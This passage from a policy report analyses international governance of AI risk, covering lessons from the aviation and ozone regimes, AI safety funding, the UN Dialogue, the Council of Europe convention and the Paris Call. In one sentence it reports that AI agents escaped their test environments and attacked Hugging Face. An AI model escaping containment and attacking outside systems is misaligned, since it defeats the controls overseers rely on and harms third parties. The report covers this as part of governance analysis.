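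Countries can also lose by complying. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments banned travellers from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. This gives health ministries a reason to delay reporting the next variant. In aviation, by contrast, a country loses access by failing to oversee its airlines.

Donors created the Pandemic Fund in 2022, ten years after the first deadline. In its first two rounds it awarded $885 million for surveillance, laboratories and staff in 75 countries, or about $12 million per country. By then Covid-19 had cost the world trillions of dollars. The fund began too late to show what the regulations would have achieved with funding from the start.

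#### Did capacity predict Covid-19 deaths?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by two American institutions and the Economist's research unit, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for preparedness. Both then had high death rates from Covid-19, and critics concluded that such scores were worthless or even misleading. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* partly supported the critics. It found no meaningful link between common preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, but countries with more trust in government and among citizens tended to have fewer infections.

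Defenders of the scores replied that the comparison was unfair. Well-prepared countries test more people, so they record more of their Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries have older populations, who were more likely to die. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues compared excess deaths, which include those that doctors never recorded as Covid-19, and adjusted for age. In this comparison, countries with higher scores did better on average, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

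The second study makes the more convincing comparison, but the limits of technical capacity could explain the findings of both. A laboratory can identify a virus, but it cannot make a president act on the result or persuade people to accept the rules. A capacity score can therefore predict average results fairly well and still be badly wrong about a particular country.

#### The Pandemic Agreement

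WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It calls for states to improve prevention and surveillance and to give poorer countries better access to vaccines and medicines. Members left the hardest issue to negotiate for an annex. Countries that share samples of dangerous viruses want a guaranteed share of the vaccines companies develop from them, and countries with large drug companies are reluctant to promise too much. The agreement could not open for signature until members had adopted the annex, and the talks continued into 2026. Once open, it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

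The annex would give weak states something to bargain with. Under the 2005 regulations, a country that found a new virus had to warn others and received little in return. If sharing a sample also secured vaccines, a poor country's government would have its own reason to pay for a laboratory that could detect new viruses.

### Why the results differed

| Regime | Measure of capacity | Help for weak states | Cost of failure | Result |
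|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Audit by ICAO | Training and regional inspectors | Restrictions on US and EU routes | Average score up from 62% to 69% in ten years |
| Money laundering | Evaluation by other governments | Training, and more time for the poorest | Loss of foreign capital | Satisfactory laws in 76% of countries, but weak results |
| Ozone | Tonnes reported each year, with independent air samples | Ten-year delay and $4.49 billion in approved funding | No trade in CFCs with members | Almost all CFC use ended by 2010, with some breaches |
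| Disease | Self-assessment, then voluntary outside reviews | Little dedicated money before 2022 | None | 42 of 193 states met the 2012 deadline |

The ozone regime combined help with a penalty and has the best record, while the disease regime began with neither and has the worst. This supports using both, but four cases cannot prove it, because the tasks also differed in difficulty. A factory only has to replace its CFC equipment once, whereas a disease laboratory continuously needs staff, chemicals and electricity, and a country loses its capacity when the technicians emigrate. Countries also have to keep paying aviation inspectors and financial investigators.

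Free riding does little to weaken airline bans or grey-listing. An airline ban protects the country that imposes it, so the United States and the EU have a reason to enforce it even if nobody else does. Grey-listing needs no enforcement by governments, because banks react to it out of self-interest.

### Could the same methods work for AI?

The ozone regime had four advantages that an AI regime may lack. Outsiders could measure what states did, a state that refused would lose trade, factories had a substitute for CFCs, and rich countries gained more than they paid.

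#### A measurable standard

An auditor could copy much of ICAO's method to judge a country's AI regulator. The auditor might ask whether the law applies to foreign developers, whether anyone can test a model in the local language, and whether banks know whom to contact about fraud. As in aviation audits, questions that do not apply to a country would be left out. Paraguay would not be asked about building frontier AI because it builds none, so it could get a full score with a small office.

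But the African aviation scores suggest that laws would improve first and enforcement last. A practical test like the one in *Global Shell Games* would be harder to pass through compliance on paper alone. An auditor could send the government a mock intrusion report at night from an unfamiliar address and time the response. Australia would probably have scored well on an audit of its laws and staff, but it might have failed this test in September 2026, when almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion.

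The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than a tonne of CFCs, especially in Kiswahili and other languages in which automated graders do badly. Computing power is easier to measure, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run needs. Outsiders could also look for large data centres by their electricity use, but they have no equivalent of air sampling for CFCs that would reveal what a company is training inside one.

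#### Something to lose

Banning imports of a country's AI has little effect if the country exports almost none, just as the FAA's ratings matter little to a country whose airlines never fly to the United States. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would therefore put pressure on such countries mainly through its limits on chips and models, not through its import bans.

Access to chips is a more promising source of leverage because it affects the countries that could become dangerous. Suppose a government wants 20,000 advanced chips for a data centre where a foreign developer will store a frontier model. The exporting countries could withhold approval until inspectors had checked the site's security and the police's plan for responding to a break-in. This requirement would not penalise governments that did not want such a data centre.

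A public list of unsafe hosts could also work like the grey list, since developers, insurers and investors would have reason to avoid the states on it. Experience with money laundering suggests that nervous companies might withdraw harmless services too, such as a hospital's diagnostic software. It also suggests that a frontier state might stay off the list despite behaving worse than states on it, as the United States stayed off the grey list while allowing anonymous companies.

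#### A substitute

Under the Montreal Protocol, states could keep using refrigerators while phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some AI rules could work in the same way. A ministry that uses a chatbot with poor safeguards can switch to a safer one, provided it performs about as well and costs about the same. A data centre can move a frontier model to better-protected machines while still serving its customers. A fund could pay the difference in cost for these changes, as the Protocol's Multilateral Fund does.

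No safe substitute exists for people who want the dangerous ability itself. A gang that uses AI to defraud pensioners would not switch to a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud. A fund also cannot offer a substitute to a frontier state that expects a military advantage from a more capable model, because the state wants the capability that makes the model dangerous.

#### Rich states that gain by paying

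Rich countries paid to protect the ozone layer because they themselves benefited. The closest parallel in AI is the security of model weights. Suppose better security at a foreign data centre costs $30 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a theft from 5% to 1%. If a theft would do $2 billion of damage to rich countries, they would avoid $80 million of expected damage a year, so they would gain even if they paid the whole bill.

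Rich countries would gain less from testing whether a chatbot helps fraudsters in Khmer, because most of the victims would be Cambodian. Such testing resembles disease surveillance before Covid-19. Rich countries would benefit from an occasional warning, but could not tell in advance which country it would come from and might delay payment until after a disaster.

The table applies the four conditions to tasks that a country with few AI specialists might face.

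| Task | Can outsiders measure it? | Would the state lose something by refusing? | Is there a substitute? | Would rich states gain by paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting frontier model weights in a local data centre | Mostly, through inspections | Yes, chips and investment | Yes, a more secure site | Yes |
| Reporting AI incidents to other countries | Partly, by testing response times | Little | Not needed | Yes, but they cannot know how much |
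| Stopping AI-assisted fraud against people abroad | Partly, from police and bank records | Perhaps access to payment systems | No, because criminals want the harmful use | Yes, if their citizens are victims |
| Testing imported chatbots in a local language | Partly, because methods are unreliable | Little | Yes, a safer chatbot | Little |

Only the first task closely resembles the ozone problem. Even there, a fund would have to pay for guards and software updates every year, not just for one conversion. Countries that report incidents need protection, since a government that admits to a break-in could lose investment as South Africa lost visitors. Other governments could promise not to restrict trade or withdraw chips in response to a prompt report.

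For the language tests, sharing staff would work better than penalizing states that cannot comply. Countries with related languages could share one team of testers, as groups of states already share aviation inspectors.

A ten-year grace period would be far too long for a country with large data centres, because the abilities of AI agents on software tasks double in months. It would be much safer for a country without such data centres. The Montreal Protocol gave extra time only to developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs. An AI agreement could similarly base the delay on whether a country has fewer than a set number of advanced chips, and require a government that wanted to exceed that number to prove first that it could protect its chips.

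## Where the money for cross-border AI risk goes

Before governments create a fund for AI like the one for the ozone layer, they need to know what they already spend on cross-border AI risk. Public figures are incomplete, and most record what a government announced, which may differ from what it later paid.

### Institutes, regulators and the UN

The clearest figures for AI safety institutes date from when they were founded. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget, and Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its own. These sums cover different periods and tasks, and do not show what the institutes spend in 2026. It is unclear how much Kenya's institute spends.

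Canada's budget put C$2 billion into computing power for researchers and companies, 40 times as much as it gave the safety institute. It also gave C$5.1 million to an office meant to enforce a planned AI law that parliament never passed.

The European Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office it set up in 2024. The office applies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models but also promotes research and innovation, so only some of its staff can investigate frontier developers. It is unclear how much of its money goes to enforcement.

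The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue on AI governance may have little money of their own. A draft resolution (United Nations, 2025) asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN would disclose. United Nations University describes staff cuts and mergers across the UN, so those resources are under pressure. Participants in a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the panel has a mandate for three years and the Dialogue for only one more session.

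Some governments need financial help to attend the Dialogue. CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, supported the co-chairs' call for states, companies and others to help pay for the travel of delegates from developing countries. But a regulator might hesitate to criticise an AI company that had paid for their flight.

Private investment in AI is far larger than any of these sums. As of their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure shows how fast the industry is growing as regulators try to follow it, but not how much governments should spend on safety, because testing a model costs much less than building the data centres that run it.

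### The proposed UN fund

In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. At their planned rate of spending, the four companies would spend $3 billion in about a day and a half. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0 (little computing power, data or expertise) to tier 4 (developers of leading models). The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. It would pay for skills, data, basic computing power, the reuse of existing models and a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

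Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The UN also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, or 1 to 5 cents on a $100 purchase. Even at the higher rate, the platforms would need $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. The UN's precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year.

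Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donors would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and a treasurer would sell bonds and gradually repay them with the donors' payments. The vaccine alliance Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. The method suits training and buildings better than chips, since donors could still be paying for a chip long after it was obsolete. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

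The fund still needs donors. In a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published by the UN as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion but named no pledges. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on its 2024 digital agreement, marks a step on AI financing as completed, but that step was only the submission of the Secretary-General's report.

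The proposal covers training for regulators but does not specify their share of the fund. They would need only a small part of it. If each member of the eight-person team in the Cambodian example cost $50,000 a year, the team would cost $400,000 a year, and one such team in each of the 92 states the UN classes as vulnerable would cost about $37 million a year. Legal costs and access to models would add to this, but $1 billion would pay the salaries for 27 years.

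### American, Chinese and Emirati offers

The United States has tied its largest recent offer to supply chains. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* invited applications for one to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each. The total available was about $50 million, so one applicant could receive all of it. The money comes from the Pax Fund, which repurposes money from the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chip manufacturing.

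The project would build a digital system that records where chips, minerals and other goods come from and who has handled them. Customs officers in Panama would test it first. AI software would compare cargo documents with X-ray images, and shipments that passed would get faster clearance. Other countries could join if the pilot succeeded.

This system could help governments find smuggled chips. A body like the one Trager and colleagues propose would need such information to track advanced chips. The system would not test models or investigate fraud.

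The U.S. Department of State also offered a single award of $4 million over three years for AI innovation and adoption abroad.

China's offer is harder to value. In July 2026, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. The offer would be worth $10 million if each place were a one-week seminar costing $2,000, and $100 million if each were a year of study costing $20,000. The content matters as much as the price, since a seminar on using AI in farming would not prepare an official to inspect a data centre.

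The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later, an official said that just over 10% was being deployed (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's export finance office supports Emirati exporters in the scheme, and its financing can include loans to governments that buy from them. An African ministry could therefore go into debt for a data centre and still have nobody to test the systems it runs.

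Some help comes as expertise instead of money. In Geneva in July 2026, research centres founded a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building. Its members come from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University, which hosts the Chinese centre. That centre led the preparations with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. The members plan joint courses and wider access to open data and computing power. The network's budget is unclear.

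### How the money divides by purpose

The largest public sums go to building and using AI. The UN report cites an EU plan for €200 billion of investment and a $60 billion fund that a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create, both from early 2025. It cautions that governments and others made several such announcements without clearly identifying the source of the money.

| Purpose | Known sums | Unclear |
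|---|---|---|
| Adoption and infrastructure | EU plan, €200 billion; African fund, $60 billion; proposed UN fund, $1–3 billion; UAE initiative, $1 billion; US adoption award, $4 million | How much donors and investors will actually pay |
| Supply chains | Pax Silica project, about $50 million | Which applicants received awards |
| Testing and research | At foundation: UK, £100 million; Canada, C$50 million; US, up to $10 million | Spending in 2026, and the cost of the UN panel |
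| Enforcement | Canada's planned office, C$5.1 million | The EU AI Office's enforcement budget |
| Incident response | None | The cost of the US clearinghouse and the US–China channel |

The clearinghouse in the last row is a US plan for the government and companies to coordinate how they find and fix software flaws. The president ordered it in June 2026.

The table probably understates spending on incident response, because police forces and cybersecurity agencies pay for much of it from general budgets. It may also overstate infrastructure spending, since large investment plans often include private money that governments only hope to attract. Even so, the gap between the top row and the others is too wide for these errors to explain.

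### Who decides where the money goes

Under the UN proposal, a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other groups would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess projects, and the UN would publish contributions and decisions. The ozone regime's Multilateral Fund gives donors and recipients an equal number of seats, which the UN does not propose for this fund.

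The US State Department keeps much tighter control of its Pax Silica project. Only American companies, nonprofits and universities may apply, and the department approves each stage of the work and every foreign participant. It says the project should create American jobs and produce "multi-billion dollar deals for U.S. companies".

The project lists 21 eligible countries and economies, none of them African. When someone asked whether Nigeria could benefit, the U.S. Department of State (2026) replied that activities were limited to those on the list. The list includes Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which all signed the agreement for China's AI organisation, which shows that alliance with the United States is not the only criterion. Japan and Norway are also on it, so poverty cannot be the criterion.

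Under the Emirati scheme, exporters have been asking for finance to expand in Africa, so their plans help determine which countries benefit. Exporters have a reason to choose places with paying customers. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who heads the international arm of the Emirati AI company G42, has said the initiative should also help African countries build their own abilities.

None of these programmes chooses recipients by how much danger they could pose to other countries. A programme that did would start with foreign data centres that store frontier models and police forces in places where fraud gangs operate. The UN fund would start with the countries that have the least AI capacity. That is a sound way to reduce inequality, but those countries add little to the risk from frontier training.

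### Duplicated work and neglected tasks

There is better evidence of duplicated aid and advice than of institutes repeating each other's tests, which critics say results from fragmented funding. Marianna Richardson, who heads an AI working group at the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) that UN bodies had 508 AI tools in use, that these were hard to find, and that duplication persisted. The UN launched a shared website to address this. Training overlaps too, since the UN-backed network, China and an International Telecommunication Union coalition with 50 partners all offer or plan AI courses. But a beginners' course in Hindi does not replace one for judges in French, so the number of courses is a poor measure of waste.

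Members of the institute network divided languages and tasks among themselves in their joint testing exercises, which suggests that they avoided some duplication. Repeating a test can also be useful when automated graders often disagree with people. Britain and the United States both test frontier models before release, and some of that work probably overlaps, but nobody can tell how much money this wastes without knowing what each institute spends.

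Stronger evidence supports the claim that fragmented funding leaves some regions uncovered. The UN calculated in 2025 that even if the planned African fund reached all 54 African countries, recently announced funding might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. Newer offers may have reduced that number. Kazakhstan is eligible for Pax Silica money, for example, and Cambodia belongs to the UN-backed network and has signed the agreement for China's AI organisation.

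AI also works much better in some languages than in others. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reports Gates Foundation figures showing that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba. These figures measure usefulness rather than safety, but a bank that relied on such a system to detect fraudulent calls would miss much more fraud in Yoruba than in English. An export finance scheme has little reason to pay for better tests.

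Fragmentation is only part of the reason for this gap. Companies earn more from English than from Yoruba, and a single world fund could also neglect Yoruba if its donors did not care. A central body could at least see which languages nobody was testing.

Another claim is that donors acting separately neglect work that mainly benefits people outside the recipient country. None of the aid programmes described here sets aside money for warning other countries about AI incidents or for guarding a foreign developer's model weights, which fits the claim. But the programmes also set aside nothing for testing chatbots in local languages, which would mainly help people in the recipient country. The donors may instead prefer projects that help them sell technology or that produce something visible. An Emirati development fund plans to monitor its projects by satellite, which can show whether a data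 centre is finished but not whether a regulator is effective.

The institutes are a partial exception, since they publish testing methods that regulators abroad can use. But Britain has less reason to pay for an incident desk in Paraguay than for research that also protects people at home.

### The case against a pooled fund

Pooling donors' money in one fund would make it easier to cover countries that donors overlook, though the fund can still depend on a few donors. CCG Delhi wants the UN Dialogue to advance the proposed fund. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls more generally for governments to finance their commitments.

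The UN takes the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. The fund pays countries when they reach agreed targets, and both donors and recipients sit on its board. It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026) reports that all but one of the fund's ten leading donors reduced their pledges for 2026–2028. The funding round ended with $12.64 billion (Global Fund, 2026), about 70% of the $18 billion that Human Rights Watch says the fund needed.

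The United States pledged $4.6 billion, more than a third of the total. According to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*, the State Department considered the fund consistent with its "America First" principles, and full payment depends partly on whether other donors increase their contributions. When a large donor sets such a condition, one government's cut can lead to another. Separate programmes avoid this problem, since a British cut would not stop China from offering training places.

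A pooled fund may also pay too slowly for AI, because donors have to make pledges, agree on rules and appoint experts before the first country can apply. If a regulator asks for help with a new chatbot that gives fraudsters instructions in Khmer, and the money arrives 18 months later, the developer may already have replaced the model several times. Separate funding can be faster. The US State Department planned to start its Pax Silica project about three months after it first invited applications. But the UAE, which also funds separately, was deploying only about a tenth of its money after a year.

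Funding can reward the wrong results even when it arrives quickly. The UN wants to link some payments to milestones, and a published strategy is much easier to check than a regulator's ability to stop a harmful service. As evidence that training works, the UN reports that more than 87% of graduates of a German programme for officials implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But African states improved their aviation laws faster than they learned to correct safety problems, and a fund that paid for strategies could produce the same imbalance in AI. The fund could instead pay when a regulator completed a test in the local language or responded promptly to a mock incident.

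Donors who refuse to pool their money could still coordinate. The UN proposes a platform where they would meet every quarter to share their plans, which could prevent two of them from funding the same course. But each donor would keep control of its own budget, so none would have to pay for countries the others left out.

A small reserve inside a pooled fund would address that problem more directly. If the UN fund raised $1 billion and set aside a tenth for regulators, it could pay the salaries of an eight-person team in each of the 92 vulnerable states for more than two and a half years. Governments would then have to take over the salaries, so the fund should require a plan for that handover before it hires anyone.

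## Can universal talks bind the strongest states?

A UN fund could hire regulators in 92 states without American or Chinese money, but rules for frontier developers have little effect without the United States and China, whose governments have power over most of those developers. A forum of all states gives small countries a say in the rules, which may make people everywhere more willing to accept them. But if the forum works by consensus, it may adopt only what its most reluctant powerful member will accept.

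Suppose governments are deciding how strictly to test frontier models, on a scale from 1 (developers publish a summary of their own tests) to 5 (outside inspectors can stop a release). Most states would accept 4, but the United States would accept only 1. If they decided by consensus, they would settle on 1. They could adopt 4 by majority vote, but the United States could refuse to join, and the rule would not apply in California.

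The UN has no easy legal way to bind the strongest states. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but on AI they can only recommend what states should do. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Security Council can impose duties on every member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed a year earlier to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). Members adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the official record of the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

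The United States could have asked for a vote and opposed the resolution. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It may have let the AI resolution pass because neither the panel nor the Dialogue could bind it.

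The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but its role is explicitly non-political, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. It therefore assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. In September 2026 it described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. A regulator in Nairobi can learn from that description how such an attack works, but the panel does not tell governments whether to license the tests that led to it. If it did, governments that opposed licences would have a reason to challenge its science as well.

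#### The Geneva session

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers attended. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

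The American role is less clear. Aneja and Gupta refer to the "absence of the United States" but also describe the country as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue, so it may have sent a delegation that did little. Either way, the talks lacked the full participation of the leading state in frontier AI.

The states that did take part disagreed about basic principles. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The statements from Turkey, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China (which speaks for most developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. An American return would therefore not have been enough to produce a strict agreement.

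Access to technology was the common theme, and EJIL: Talk! suggests that talks on it could lead to commitments. A frontier state has little reason to object, because wider access brings its companies more customers. But Aneja and Gupta criticise the assumption that more access is always desirable, and they found that the Dialogue paid little attention to who was responsible for harm. The Dialogue also largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. A draft resolution the United Nations circulated in July 2025 had limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

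#### What governments agreed on

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, in which they saw four areas of emerging agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network, these included the call for "capacity, not access alone" and the need to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also describes the protection of children from AI-related harm as a prominent recurring theme.

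According to the co-chairs, governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The governments had agreed on aims that few would oppose in public, but not on whether a central body should pursue them or which companies would have to change anything.

The dispute sharpened in New York that month. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot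 be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, but neither it nor the United States has to accept a binding decision it dislikes.

#### The task for May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, took on the role in October 2026. They must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments can decide the Dialogue's future.

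A common understanding would bind nobody, but a narrow one could still be useful. For example, governments might agree that a serious incident includes any unauthorised access by an AI agent to a government system, and that a warning should name the system, the time and the data involved. Kenya could put this definition into its own law, whereas an agreement that incidents are important would give it nothing it could use. A developer that had already prepared such reports for one country could easily send them to others.

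Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to go further by separating questions that still need debate from harms that researchers have already documented, and by developing mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for those harms. The Dialogue has no legal authority to enforce either. More practically, they suggest that it could give regulators and civil society groups procurement standards, reporting systems and methods for gathering evidence, which would help a weak state even if Washington ignored them. They also want regular regional meetings with the resources to influence the agenda, which would bring in evidence from places where people use the systems.

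### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that rely on AI.

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China, according to Verdragenbank. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, fifteen of which had signed. It would take effect at least three months after meeting that requirement.

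The convention would still leave states much freedom. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party decides whether to apply its obligations to other companies or address their risks in another way. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. The convention also excludes national defence and largely exempts national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions to limit the convention's effect. The United States could ratify and still choose other measures for private developers, so ratification alone would not force OpenAI to test a model.

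A state that violated the convention would also face no penalty. The parties would meet in a conference to interpret the convention and follow its implementation, but the conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning body, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of binding law but so far mainly signals support for a principle. A state that signs is legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but this obligation does not require it to pass a new law or hire an inspector.

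### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Security brought companies in directly. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online. They included leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes what the signatories promised:

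- Developers will disclose the known risks of their most advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.
- Both will work on a common way to evaluate models, publish results that are not sensitive, and improve warnings about serious incidents.

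The Paris Call's evaluations would build on the network of AI safety institutes and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Call therefore addresses frontier AI more directly than the Council of Europe's convention. A regulator in Cambodia could read the published results without belonging to the network. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026).

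Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. The United States, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not listed as signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain planned to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the G20 in 2027. By the Bridgetown summit later that month, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

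In February 2025, China and 57 other countries signed an earlier declaration in Paris calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). In November 2026, American companies accepted more specific promises than that declaration contained, although their government did not sign.

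### The call from Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. At the end, António Guterres called on UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He said governments needed "a common foundation for AI safety" and that protections were still fragmented, according to dpa-AFX.

The call is a request to start talks, so it creates no duties yet. Its name does not show whether the result would be binding, since the United States has used the same name for a voluntary guide since 2023. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it. The May Dialogue would be an obvious place to start, but its co-chairs already have less than seven months to find common understandings.

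The summit also showed that states and companies can have conflicting priorities. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to regulate could restrain the concentration of power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that AI was in some ways outpacing safety work but wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

| Instrument | Who has accepted it | Main duty | Enforcement | Position of frontier states |
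|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote | None for developers | None | China takes part; US absent or marginal in Geneva |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Review by a conference of parties, once in force | US signed; China did not |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by the Bridgetown summit | Independent evaluation, incident warnings and a way to shut models down | None announced | Neither was among the first six countries |
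| Bridgetown call | No parties, since it only proposes talks | Begin discussing a framework | None | No announced commitment by either |

### Why the commitments are weak

Chatham House puts much of the blame on rivalry between the United States and China. Much like Leicht, it argues that the United States does not need a treaty to regulate its companies and that China will not open its models to outside checks. Each country also fears that restraint would let the other pull ahead.

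Rivalry explains well why there are no strict rules for frontier developers, but it does not explain why Iceland or Montenegro has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, since neither is racing to build the most capable model. Portfolio gives the simpler reason that signing is easier than completing the parliamentary votes and legal checks that ratification requires. Governments may also worry that the conference of parties will gradually reduce their freedom to regulate. For some of these states, help with legal drafting might do more than an agreement between the United States and China.

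Companies have also weakened rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million. France and Germany pressed the EU to soften the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for their companies' competitiveness. Macron's government did so only a few years before it asked developers to accept the Paris principles.

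Lobbying cannot fully explain the weak promises, since several leading developers signed the Paris Call when the American government did not. But a text without penalties is easier to sign than one that could block a company's release. The signatures show that these companies are willing to make public promises, though letting an outsider publish an unfavourable result would be a harder test.

Rapid progress in AI makes negotiators' work harder. The Council of Europe's negotiations took two years. At the doubling rate that the UN's panel found, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks would grow about 11 to 64 times in that period. Hoxtell notes that the convention relies on technology-neutral principles, so it will not become obsolete as quickly as a list of dangerous models would. But regulators can learn little from such principles about what to test. Governments could combine a stable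 treaty with technical annexes that experts update every few months, although a reluctant state might insist on approving each change.

Governments also disagree about the danger. Companies carry out most technical evaluations and have commercial reasons to withhold the results, so officials often cannot tell what a model can do. The UN's panel and the public results promised in Paris could narrow this disagreement but would not remove it, because two governments can agree that an accident has a 5% chance of happening and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

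States sometimes sign treaties before the science is settled. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still investigating what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States nevertheless expected the protocol's benefits to exceed its costs many times over. It does not expect a comparable return from strict AI rules, so better science would probably help most if it also showed frontier states how much they would lose in an accident.

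### Do strong rules follow disasters?

Many people expect governments to accept binding rules only after a disaster. Chatham House points to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety rules, and to the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators made banks hold more capital. A crisis can change what governments want, because voters can see the harm and companies find it harder to argue for delay.

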